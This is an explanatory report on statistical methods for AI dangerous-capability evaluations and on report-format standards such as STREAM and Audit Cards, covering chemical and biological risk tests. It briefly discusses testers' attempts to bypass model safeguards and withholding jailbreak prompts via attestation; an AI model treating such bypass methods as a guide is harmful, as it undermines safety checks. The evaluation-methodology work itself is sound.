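Here V is the variance in the model's success rate from item to item, W is the average variance of its answers to the same item, and K is the number of answers per item. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. On a 33-item test, the standard error is then 8.7 points with one answer per item and 6.2 with four. It never falls below 5.0, however many times the model answers, so after a few answers per item, only adding items reduces it much.

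An agent's score can vary considerably between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of 12 configurations ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, which in theory removes randomness from a model's choice of words. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested. In one of his examples, it also triples the variance between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

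A plan also has to define success over several attempts. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five. The 15.5 per cent figure would matter to a company choosing a reliable programming assistant, while the 52.9 per cent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry.

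Repeats can be expensive, so testers need a pilot or earlier results to find out whether they are worth the money. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a study in which models revised their own test software, estimates that evaluating each version ten times instead of once would have cost about $145,000 more. With 27 independent series of revisions, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average change of about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited repeats would have lowered the change it could detect with the same chance to between 2.1 and 5.9 points, depending on how noisy a single run is.

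*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-3, uses the same split to define two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a model's success rate on the fixed items in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy is its success rate on all items of the same kind. Only the randomness of the answers makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, so V drops out of the formula for that measure. With ten answers to each of 33 items in the example above, the standard error is 2.2 points for benchmark accuracy and 5.5 for generalised accuracy. The same data could therefore show a clear difference between two models on the benchmark but not on the wider class of items.

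Generalised accuracy is normally the right measure for a dangerous capability, because attackers won't limit themselves to the questions in a test. But its confidence interval covers only questions that the experts who wrote the test might have produced, because the test questions aren't a random sample of the problems a weapons maker would face. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the items are a complete list of what matters.

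Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models to estimate generalised accuracy more precisely. A simple version is a Rasch model that treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a distribution. The analysis estimates that distribution from all the AI models' answers together, then calculates how well each model would do on new items.

The researchers tested 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, the statistical mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. They also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the frontier models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the frontier models. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the frontier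 models averaged about 83 per cent. They answered each table-reading question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others, while on the logical fallacies task they were less consistent on any given question.

NIST presents the method as one promising approach rather than a universal rule. Its narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulties are distributed. A narrower interval makes it easier to clear the model in a rule-out test, so it would be safer to require the simple interval to be below the threshold too. A tester with one new model and 33 private questions will also have little data for estimating the difficulties.

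### Items that come in groups

Benchmarks often have several questions about the same text, experiment or piece of software. A model that misunderstands the experiment may get all of its questions wrong, so five such questions provide less information than five unrelated ones. For groups of m items whose scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance grows by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

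With 200 items in 40 groups of five and a within-group correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 items give about as much information as 91 independent ones (200 / 2.2), and the margin of error around a 50 per cent score grows from 6.9 to 10.3 percentage points.

The effect can be much larger. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage roughly tripled an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP, a benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones.

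Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the second case, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time. Writing more variants hardly helps in such a case, since going from five to ten per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2 per cent.

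With few groups, testers can't estimate the correlation well from the test itself, so Qiu recommends using earlier systems' results. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, results from just three earlier systems predicted quite well how much the spread would grow when tasks came from only two software projects. The correlation there was only about 0.04, so testers shouldn't assume a large design effect everywhere. For a biology test, the groups might be pathogens or laboratory scenarios. The plan should give the number of groups as well as items.

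### Comparing two models

When two models answer different items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). When they answer the same items, testers can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and use the variance of those differences, D. This is usually smaller, because similar models tend to find the same items hard. The number of items needed to detect a true difference of δ is

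n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × D / δ²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. This chance is called the test's power.

If two models score about 50 per cent and differ by 5 points, D without pairing is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the test needs 1,570 items for each model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired variance is about the same as the variance of one model's score. On those benchmarks, pairing reduces D to about 0.25, and the test needs 785 items.

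Averaging several answers per item reduces D further. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, Wang found that the paired standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half that due to random variation in the answers. If this random variation accounts for four-fifths of D, averaging ten answers per item reduces D to 0.07. The table applies these three values of D to two of Anthropic's tests.

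| Design | Items needed to detect 5 points | Detectable difference with 279 items (VCT) | Detectable difference with 33 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 1,570 per model | 12 points | 34 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 785 | 8 points | 24 points |
| Paired, ten answers per item | 220 | 4 points | 13 points |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differed by only 3 or 4 points on the VCT, so an evaluator would need a paired comparison and many repeats to have a good chance of telling them apart.

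In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 items, so he suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example contains an arithmetic error, since two variances of 1/12 with a correlation of 0.5 give a D of 1/12, not 1/9. Correcting it reduces the answer to about 727 items. His advice is still reasonable because the example assumes no randomness in the answers, and real tests usually have some.

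A developer must not take "no significant difference" as evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one, because a test with too few items will nearly always produce that result. For a relative capability assessment, the plan should set a margin, such as 5 points, and require the whole interval for the difference to be below it. With one answer to each of the VCT's 279 items, the upper limit is about 6 points above the observed difference, so even a new model with the same score as the old one would fail. With ten answers per item, the upper limit would be about 3 points above it, and the same model would pass.

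### Many tests at once

Comparing ten models in pairs takes 45 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent level, about two would look significant even if all ten models were equally good. *evalci* (2026), a software library, corrects for every comparison, including those the user might prefer not to report. One of its options is Holm's method, which ranks the comparisons by p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good). With 45 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead fits one mixed model to all the scores, and shows that Miller's formulas for pairs and groups are special cases of it.

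Whether a release decision needs a correction for multiple tests depends on how the developer combines them. Suppose five independent tests each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the model only has to pass one of them, the chance of a wrong clearance rises to 23 per cent, so the developer needs a correction. If it must pass all five, no correction is needed, but harmless models will fail more often. A harmless model that passes each test 80 per cent of the time will pass all five only 33 per cent of the time.

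Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a test less safe. If a developer acts only when a score is significantly above a danger threshold, correcting for ten tests raises the required margin from about 2 standard errors to about 2.8. A developer could therefore suppress an alarm by adding nine irrelevant tests.

### Graders and human participants

None of these formulas accounts for errors in grading. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied tests in which one language model grades another's answers. In applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent smaller than those that allowed for the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Adding items makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that the grader may have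 shifted. A small pilot with several graders and prompts can measure the problem.

Human graders are another source of error, and Anthropic considered its 33-question test unreliable for that reason. But Opus 4 scored 17, so graders would have had to misjudge ten questions in the same direction for its true score to reach the threshold of 27.

Studies with human participants have the smallest samples. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic divided the Opus 4 score by the internet-only score to get an uplift of 2.53 times. It regarded up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. If the 13 points describe the uncertainty in the averages, changing the internet-only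 average alone by 13 points up or down would make the uplift 1.7 or 5.3. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the danger, which was the right conclusion to draw from such a small trial.

### A filled-in analysis plan

The plan below is for a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its threshold, the novices' score of 60 per cent, comes from the example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

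| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Generalised accuracy is below 60 per cent |
| Model | The final snapshot and a helpful-only version, each in a fixed harness; the higher score counts |
| Items | 240 items not used for tuning: 60 laboratory scenarios with four questions each |
| Runs | Five answers per item at the normal temperature, so 1,200 answers from each version |
| Main measure | The share of the five answers that are correct, averaged over all items |
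| Secondary measure | The share of items with at least one correct answer in five, reported but not used for the decision |
| Grading | Two experts who do not know which version wrote an answer; a third settles disagreements |
| Uncertainty | A 95 per cent interval that allows for grouping by scenario; expected standard error 2.8 points |
| Power | An 80 per cent chance of clearing a version whose true rate is 52 per cent |
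| Missing data | Rerun answers lost to technical faults, at most twice; count any still missing as correct |
| Refusals | Repeat the request once in a fixed wording; count remaining refusals as correct; do not clear the model if they exceed 5 per cent |
| Many tests | The model must also pass two other registered tests, with no correction; Holm's method for comparisons with earlier models |
| Decision rule | Treat the capability as absent if the interval's upper limit is below 60 per cent; otherwise apply the safeguards. No extra runs after the result is known |

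The formulas above give the expected standard error. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, five answers per item give a variance of 1/12 + (1/6)/5 = 0.117. Groups of four with a correlation of 0.2, taken from earlier models' averaged scores, have a design effect of 1.6. The standard error is therefore √(0.117 × 1.6 / 240) = 0.028. This puts the upper limit about 5.5 points above the score, so a version must score roughly 54 per cent or less to be cleared.

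The plan includes both versions of the model because removing safeguards doesn't always raise the score. On one of Anthropic's longer virology tasks, the final versions of the Claude 4 models did better than the helpful-only ones. The novices' 60 per cent is also an estimate, and if it came from only a few people, the lower end of its interval would be a safer threshold.

The plan counts refusals and missing answers as correct. This is deliberately harsh on the developer, because a refusal does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. Suppose the higher-scoring version answers 53 per cent correctly and refuses another 2 per cent. If the testers counted the refusals as wrong, the upper limit would be 58.5 per cent and the model would pass. Because the plan counts them as correct, the score is 55 per cent and the upper limit is 60.5 per cent, so the developer has to apply the safeguards.

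## What does the STREAM standard require a model report to disclose?

An analysis plan helps outside readers only if the model report shows whether the developer followed it. For example, if a report gives a score of 55 per cent without mentioning refusals, readers can't tell how the developer counted them. STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a report should contain. Tegan McCaslin and seven colleagues, most of them from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University or the research organisation GovAI, published version 1 in August 2025 as *STREAM (ChemBio)*.

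### Scope and drafting

Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It leaves out red teaming and uplift studies, which require different details to be reported. Information counts only if it appears in the model report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives the experts' average score but the model report omits it, the report fails that criterion. This rule means readers can find all the evidence in one place.

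The checklist grew out of an earlier one that team member Luca Righetti wrote to analyse developers' tests of weapons-related abilities. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, drawing on gaps they had noticed in recent reports, and then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies commented on the merged version.

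McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid questions that a developer could answer with a vague sentence. For instance, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, rather than how the developer built the test. They also wanted reporting to add little work to a rigorous evaluation, so they wrote a three-page template and sample answers, many only a few sentences long.

The 28 criteria fall into six groups. Each criterion sets a minimum and lists the further details needed for full credit. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria are alternatives. A multiple-choice test with a human comparison has to meet 20, and an open-ended test with the same comparison normally has to meet 23.

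### The threat and the test

The three criteria in group 1 cover how a test relates to a danger. One requires the report to name at least the kind of attacker and weapon, and the AI ability that would help the attacker. For full credit, the report must also explain why the test measures that ability and where it falls short. Another criterion covers the thresholds that would count as evidence for or against the ability.

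The last criterion in the group requires a sample question with an answer, which the developer may partly redact. For full credit, the report must also state whether the sample is typical. Samples matter most for private tests. Reed and colleagues point out that readers of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 could not tell whether its 33 private questions about biological weapons tested simple recall or planning.

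Group 2 first requires the report to state the number of questions in the test. If the developer used only some of the test's questions, full credit requires the original number and how the developer選 selected them. Beam's developer gave both for its 107 virology questions. The report must also name the answer format and, for full credit, explain any departure from the test designer's recommended method. Finally, it must state who wrote the answer key and, for full credit, how it was checked.

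### Grading

The other six criteria in group 2 apply only to answers that somebody, or another model, has to judge.

| What the report describes | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | Qualifications and employer | Number, recruitment and any training |
| Their method | Grading instructions, and whether graders knew who or what wrote each answer | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
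| Their agreement | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic |
| Automated grader | The underlying model | Any changes to that model |
| Its method | Its instructions, and how it judged answers | A sample prompt, and how the developer combined repeated scores |
| Checks on it | Whether anyone compared it with people or another grader | The level of agreement and the share of the test compared, or the reason for not checking |

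A raw agreement rate can be misleading because graders sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that STREAM accepts, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader marks 80 per cent of answers as correct. They would then agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is only 0.375, which suggests that the instructions are unclear or the questions ambiguous.

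Automated graders can make errors that all go in one direction. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such graders favoured answers from their own model family, and they warn that a rigid rubric can reject a correct answer for using different units. One of the statistics they accept for checking a grader, the Spearman correlation, would miss a consistent error because it compares only the order in which two graders rank the answers. If an automated grader gave every answer one point less than the experts did, the correlation would still be 1, but the model would look less capable than it is. Developers should also report the average difference between the two sets of scores, which would reveal the error.

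### Elicitation

Group 3 covers which model the developer tested and how hard the developer tried to bring out its abilities. The report must state whether any tested version was identical to the released one and which versions had safeguards. For full credit, it must also label the versions used in each test. Those labels would have shown which version of Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test. If the developer tested only an earlier version, the report must also estimate how much the released model's ability differs.

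The next criterion covers safeguards. A report must at least list the safeguards that were active and say whether the testers tried to bypass them. For full credit, it must also give some measure of their effort, such as hours spent, or explain why they didn't try. The developer should also disclose how many questions the model refused.

The last criterion in the group has the longest list of requirements. The report must at least briefly describe the prompts, the tools, the rest of the harness, any extra training and the sampling method (for example, whether the model answered once or the testers kept the best of five answers). For full credit, the developer must also explain how it designed the prompts, give examples, and state the temperature and the limits on computing time or tokens. These details let an outside specialist judge whether a determined attacker could get better results,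 but STREAM doesn't require a minimum level of effort from the testers.

### Scores and human baselines

Group 4 requires the report to give a suitable summary of the model's performance, usually the average. A graph without numbers earns half credit. The report must also include a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. The maximum score can matter too, since one dangerous answer may be enough for an attacker.

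STREAM doesn't specify which sources of uncertainty to report. In the paper's sample text, a model averages 47.3 per cent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a confidence interval of 42.1 to 52.5. Variation between runs alone would produce about the same interval (1.96 × 8.2 / √10 ≈ 5.1 points either side). The interval therefore seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which could be as much as 14 points either side on a 48-question test. A developer could follow the sample's method, get full marks and still make its result look far too precise.

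The final criterion in group 4 differs between the main text and the scoring appendix. Both require developers to disclose whether they tried other conditions, such as different tools. For full credit, the main text also requires figures for those runs. The appendix instead requires developers to state whether the report includes the highest score from any condition and whether they checked for test questions in the training data. A developer would do best to provide all of this. In the paper's invented results, the same model averages 47 per cent with the standard set-up and 64 per cent with a better harness, more computing resources and the best of five answers. The invented experts average 62 per cent, so the model beats them only with the second set-up.

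Group 5 covers the comparisons used to interpret a model's score. If the developer compares the model with people, the report must at minimum state how many people there were, their qualifications, their average score, how much time they were allowed and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also state how they were recruited, the uncertainty in their score, their incentives and how much time they spent.

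The experts' qualifications matter because "expert" is a vague term. In the paper's example, microbiologists average 71.2 per cent on questions about modifying pathogens, their speciality, but 58.3 per cent on questions about delivery. A model that scored 65 per cent on both would outperform them only on delivery. Motivation also matters, because people who get bored and guess will set a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

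A developer may leave out human scores if it explains why collecting them would be infeasible or uninformative. It then needs another comparison, such as expert opinion or an earlier model's score. For full credit, it must also justify its choice and describe the main uncertainties. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks only slightly more capable than the last while the series as a whole reaches dangerous levels of capability.

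### Interpreting the results

The criteria in group 6 apply once to the whole set of chemical and biological tests:

- **Conclusion.** The minimum is the developer's judgement of the model's ability or risk and its effect on decisions. Full credit requires an account of which evidence counted most.
- **Falsification.** The minimum is the falsification conditions, and full credit requires a statement on registration.
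- **Forecast.** The minimum is how much performance might improve within three to six months of release, and what that would mean for the risk. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it must also look 12 to 24 months ahead. Full credit requires reasons and a rough date for the next important threshold.
- **Time for review.** The developer states how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, with a figure for full credit.
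- **Disagreement.** The minimum is whether any notable doubts or disputes arose. Full credit requires a summary and an account of how the company handled them.

The last two are unusual in a technical report, but they help readers judge how far to trust the rest. A team with two days to interpret a dozen tests is more likely to miss a problem than one with two weeks.

### How the scoring works

A scorer gives a report 0.5 points on a criterion if it meets every minimum requirement, 1 point if it also includes all or most of the further details, and 0 otherwise. A report that describes in detail how the developer recruited its experts but omits how many there were therefore gets 0 for that criterion.

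All criteria carry equal weight, so a developer earns as much for reporting the length of its review as for a full account of its elicitation. The total score is useful for comparing reports but reveals little about which gaps matter. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They kept the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

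### A short report, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes: "We tested Heron 2 on a laboratory troubleshooting test. It averaged 41 per cent, below expert level, so we consider the biological risk low." The test is multiple choice, so 20 criteria apply, and this passage satisfies only criterion 4(i), on summary statistics. The additions below would satisfy the other 19.

| Criterion | Added text |
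|---|---|
| 1(i) Threat | "The test measures virology troubleshooting, which could help a science graduate make a known virus, since failed experiments stop many novices. It does not measure manual skill." |
| 1(ii) Threshold | "Before testing, we decided that a confidence interval wholly below the experts' 55 per cent would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, because laboratory work is harder than these questions." |
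| 1(iii) Sample | "Question: 'A cell culture turned cloudy overnight. What is the likeliest cause?' Answer: 'Bacterial contamination.' This is typical in difficulty and relevance." |
| 2(i) Size | "We used all 200 questions." |
| 2(ii) Format | "Each question has four options, one of them correct, and all questions count equally." |
| 2(iii) Answer key | "Two of our employees with virology doctorates wrote the key. Two outside virologists checked it, and we dropped the questions on which they disagreed." |
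| 3(i) Version | "We tested only the released version of Heron 2, with all its safeguards on." |
| 3(ii) Safeguards | "These were refusal training and an output filter. We did not try to bypass them, because the model refused no questions." |
| 3(iii) Elicitation | "One researcher wrote one prompt in an afternoon: 'Choose the best answer.' The model answered once per run at temperature 1, with a limit of 500 tokens and no tools, scaffolding or extra training." |
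| 4(ii) Uncertainty | "The 95 per cent confidence interval is 36 to 46 per cent, from five runs." |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | "We had no time to try other conditions, so this is our highest average. We did not check the training data for test questions." |
| 5(i-a) Experts | "Twenty virologists with doctorates took the test. We recruited them by email from three universities." |
| 5(i-b) Their scores | "They took the same test and averaged 55 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 49 to 61)." |
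| 5(i-c) Their conditions | "They had four hours and internet access without AI, and earned $150 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. They spent about a minute on each question." |
| 6(i) Conclusion | "We released Heron 2 without extra safeguards, mainly because of this test. No other evidence was important." |
| 6(ii) Falsification | "An interval reaching 55 per cent would have led us to call the risk high. We gave this rule to a government institute before testing." |
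| 6(iii) Forecast | "Judging by earlier models, better prompts could add five points within six months, which would not change the risk level. Our next model may reach the threshold." |
| 6(iv) Time | "Our safety team had two days to consider the results before release." |
| 6(v) Disagreement | "One of its four members thought that one prompt was too few. The head of safety heard the objection and approved the release." |

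### What a perfect score can hide

The rewritten report scores 20 out of 20, but a careful reader should reject its conclusion because the testers tried only one prompt, gave the model no tools and little room to reason, and overruled a colleague who objected. A better set-up might well have raised the model's performance to the experts' level. The original two sentences stated the same conclusion but left out these details, so readers could not have found the flaws.

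McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can comply, provided it contains what outsiders need to find the flaws. They limited the standard's scope partly to keep it easy to use and partly because they had limited time. They also warn against using a report's score to judge whether a model is safe. Leaving outsiders to judge the quality of an evaluation is sensible while experts still disagree about how much elicitation is enough, but it works only if qualified people read the reports and developers respond to them.

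Scorers also have to judge, for example, whether a justification is adequate or whether a report includes "most" of the further details. To check consistency, five people used a near-final draft to score two recent model reports, and the team then clarified the wording. The paper gives no figure for how often the five agreed, although developers following STREAM should report such a figure when people grade a test.

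Reed and colleagues later found that applying the finished rubric "unavoidably required some subjective judgement", and they accept that reasonable observers could reach different scores. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately. All three then met to settle differences, occasionally by majority vote, and asked the companies' safety teams to flag mistakes. All three had helped to write STREAM, so people less familiar with it might disagree more often. Reed and colleagues regard version 1 as a starting point that should change as evaluation methods improve.

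STREAM requires developers to disclose some details, such as recruitment bias, only "where applicable". If a report doesn't mention recruitment bias, even a careful scorer can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions will often not affect the score. Requiring an explicit "none" for each of these details would help, because a developer would then have to make a false statement to hide a problem.

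### Withholding sensitive details

Some of the details could help an attacker, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Under STREAM's attestation rule, a developer can leave these out of the report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The developer then earns the same credit as if it had published them. For a sample question, redacting the dangerous parts is enough.

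The rule matters because developers already treat much of this information as confidential. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* puts full threat models and in-depth evaluation methods in a tier for trusted networks, not the public. Reed and colleagues add that developers may withhold elicitation details for commercial reasons. They recommend attestation in that case too.

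Third-party attestations differ in how much evidence they provide. An attester that only reports receiving the prompts confirms that they exist, while one that reports spending a week trying and failing to improve them provides evidence that the elicitation was good. McCaslin and colleagues want the third party to vouch for the rigour of the elicitation, but they set no general rule on how much an attester must check or how independent of the developer it must be. Readers should check what the attester did as well as who it was.

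### Beyond chemical and biological benchmarks

McCaslin and colleagues expected STREAM to be fairly simple to extend to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement, because details such as the model version and the number of runs matter in any field. As of December 2026, no second version or official extension is known.

An appendix to the 2025 paper gives preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends reporting how the researchers chose the task, whom they recruited, what training participants had in using AI, and which models and safeguards they used. Researchers should also disclose how they kept the groups separate. Members of the control group may use a chatbot at home or see AI-written answers in a web search, which would make the model look less helpful than it is. In a shared laboratory, one participant's contaminated equipment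 can spoil another's experiment.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), by a separate team, goes further, with 33 guidelines for planning and assessing such trials. It covers problems that medical checklists largely miss, such as a model that changes during the study. It also sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. At that level, a trial would need about 70 per cent more participants to keep an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect. Without them, researchers would be more likely to miss a real increase in danger, so the stricter level is better suited to claims that AI is beneficial than to tests meant to rule out harm.

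Safeguards need their own reporting rules because a benchmark score doesn't show how well they withstand an attack. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for judging whether safeguards work and deciding how to strengthen them as models become more capable.

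## What do the other proposed report formats add?

STREAM's criteria cover how a test worked, but not how free the evaluator was to find something unwelcome. A model report could get full marks without revealing that the developer had chosen the evaluator, paid it and given it three days with the model. In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several other formats that cover matters like these.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

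*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording the circumstances of an evaluation, either in a separate document or in a model report. The record covers the auditors' expertise and background, what they evaluated, their methods, the access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

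How an evaluator is selected and paid matters because developers decide who may test an unreleased model. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators and rehires only the one that reported the fewest problems. All three reports may be accurate, but the developer will end up working with the most lenient evaluator, and readers could not learn this from that evaluator's test details.

An audit card should also state when its findings expire, for example after substantial further training or a change to the system around the model. This would make it harder for developers to rely on old results once a model has changed.

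Staufer and colleagues checked how much of this evaluators already disclose by scoring 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points per topic for disclosure, regardless of the quality of the test, so a report that disclosed it had no outside review and explained why would have earned 2 points for review. The reports averaged 1.25 for what they evaluated and 1.15 for methods, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. None of the reports stated when its findings would expire.

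Independent evaluators did no better at reporting selection and payment. Seven of the 20 reports came from Apollo Research, METR or government institutes, and all seven scored 0 on that topic. Only three of the 20 scored above 0, and they mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human baselines. Reporting also varied within a single company. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores across all topics ranging from 0.56 to 1.44.

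The rules at the time would have done little to change this. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, eight called for disclosure about selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and two called for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources. The set included a draft European code and a US executive order that has since been repealed, so the counts reflect early 2025.

Audit cards rely on auditors to tell the truth, and they take time that a small evaluator might prefer to spend on testing. Cards after the first should take less time, though, because an evaluator's background and payment terms probably change little between tests.

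### One record for scattered scores

Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and often read them only for the main points. *Evaluation Cards*, a project of the EvalEval Coalition research group, addresses this with software instead of another form. The software gathers published results and converts them into a common machine-readable format. It shows researchers which settings are missing and gives other readers a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model.

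The software files every score under up to five levels. For example, it files the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH under the MATH family of benchmarks, then under a composite, which is a collection of several benchmarks (here, one published by the company Artificial Analysis). The remaining levels are the benchmark (MATH-500), the split or subset of questions (advanced mathematics) and the metric (accuracy). If someone filed OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology results this way, o1's 59 per cent and 35 per cent would have separate entries, because the scoring rules differed.

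The software then adds four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the settings needed to rerun the test are public.
- **Completeness:** how many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its results have an entry.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, and what risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores from different set-ups or organisations diverge.

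It gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

The researchers applied this to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For 96.5 per cent of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the temperature or the maximum answer length. On the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' entries included 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and developers' entries included none.

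Some of these gaps may come from the way the software collects data. It relies on converted files, leaderboards and volunteer contributions, so it could miss a temperature that a developer gave in an appendix. The completeness figure is especially doubtful, because many of the fields come from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. The median benchmark, which scored 10.7 per cent, or about three of 28 fields, probably had no such description, so it could have scored low even if its creators documented it well elsewhere.

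It is more telling that 98.2 per cent of the pairs had results from only one party, because readers have nothing to check those scores against. In the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, the scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold 52 per cent of the time. Some of these differences are due to chance, which the threshold ignores. If the threshold means 5 percentage points, scores from two runs of the same model with the same setup on a 100-item benchmark would differ by more than that about a third of the time, assuming that the model's success rates on the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

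The format has a field for a preregistration link, which was empty for every benchmark. The underlying framework covers decisions testers make before a run, but the software mostly leaves these decisions to separate registries because it can collect only published information.

### Outdated models in academic papers

Many academic papers test a model that newer models have already overtaken, then draw conclusions about AI in general. In an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research publications, and found 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

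One study compared the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

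The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers available in full gave the date of the test, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the rest tested 180 days before publication. The median would have been 3.83 points if they had assumed a year and 14.84 if they had assumed no delay. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure, although researchers who record the date may also be more careful in choosing a model.

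The audit's two successful confirmatory tests add little to this. One tested whether the median gap was above zero, which was nearly certain because a paper can't test a better model than the best one available. The other included only papers for which a better model from the same family existed, so the gap had to be positive. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge both problems.

About 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class. That estimate is corrected for errors by the language model that coded the papers, based on 231 papers that two people also coded. In a hypothetical case, researchers test the small model GPT-4o mini without reasoning or tools, and their abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could easily think this applies to the best models of the day. The full text often leaves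 out relevant settings too. Of the 3,052 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could check, only 36 disclosed all of them.

VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for papers that evaluate AI models. Authors state the exact model version, how and when they accessed it, why they chose that tier of model, what they compared it with, and whether their claim concerns the frontier or only cheaper models. The checklist also covers reasoning, tools, prompts, sampling and the number of runs, and ends with whether the conclusions match the evidence.

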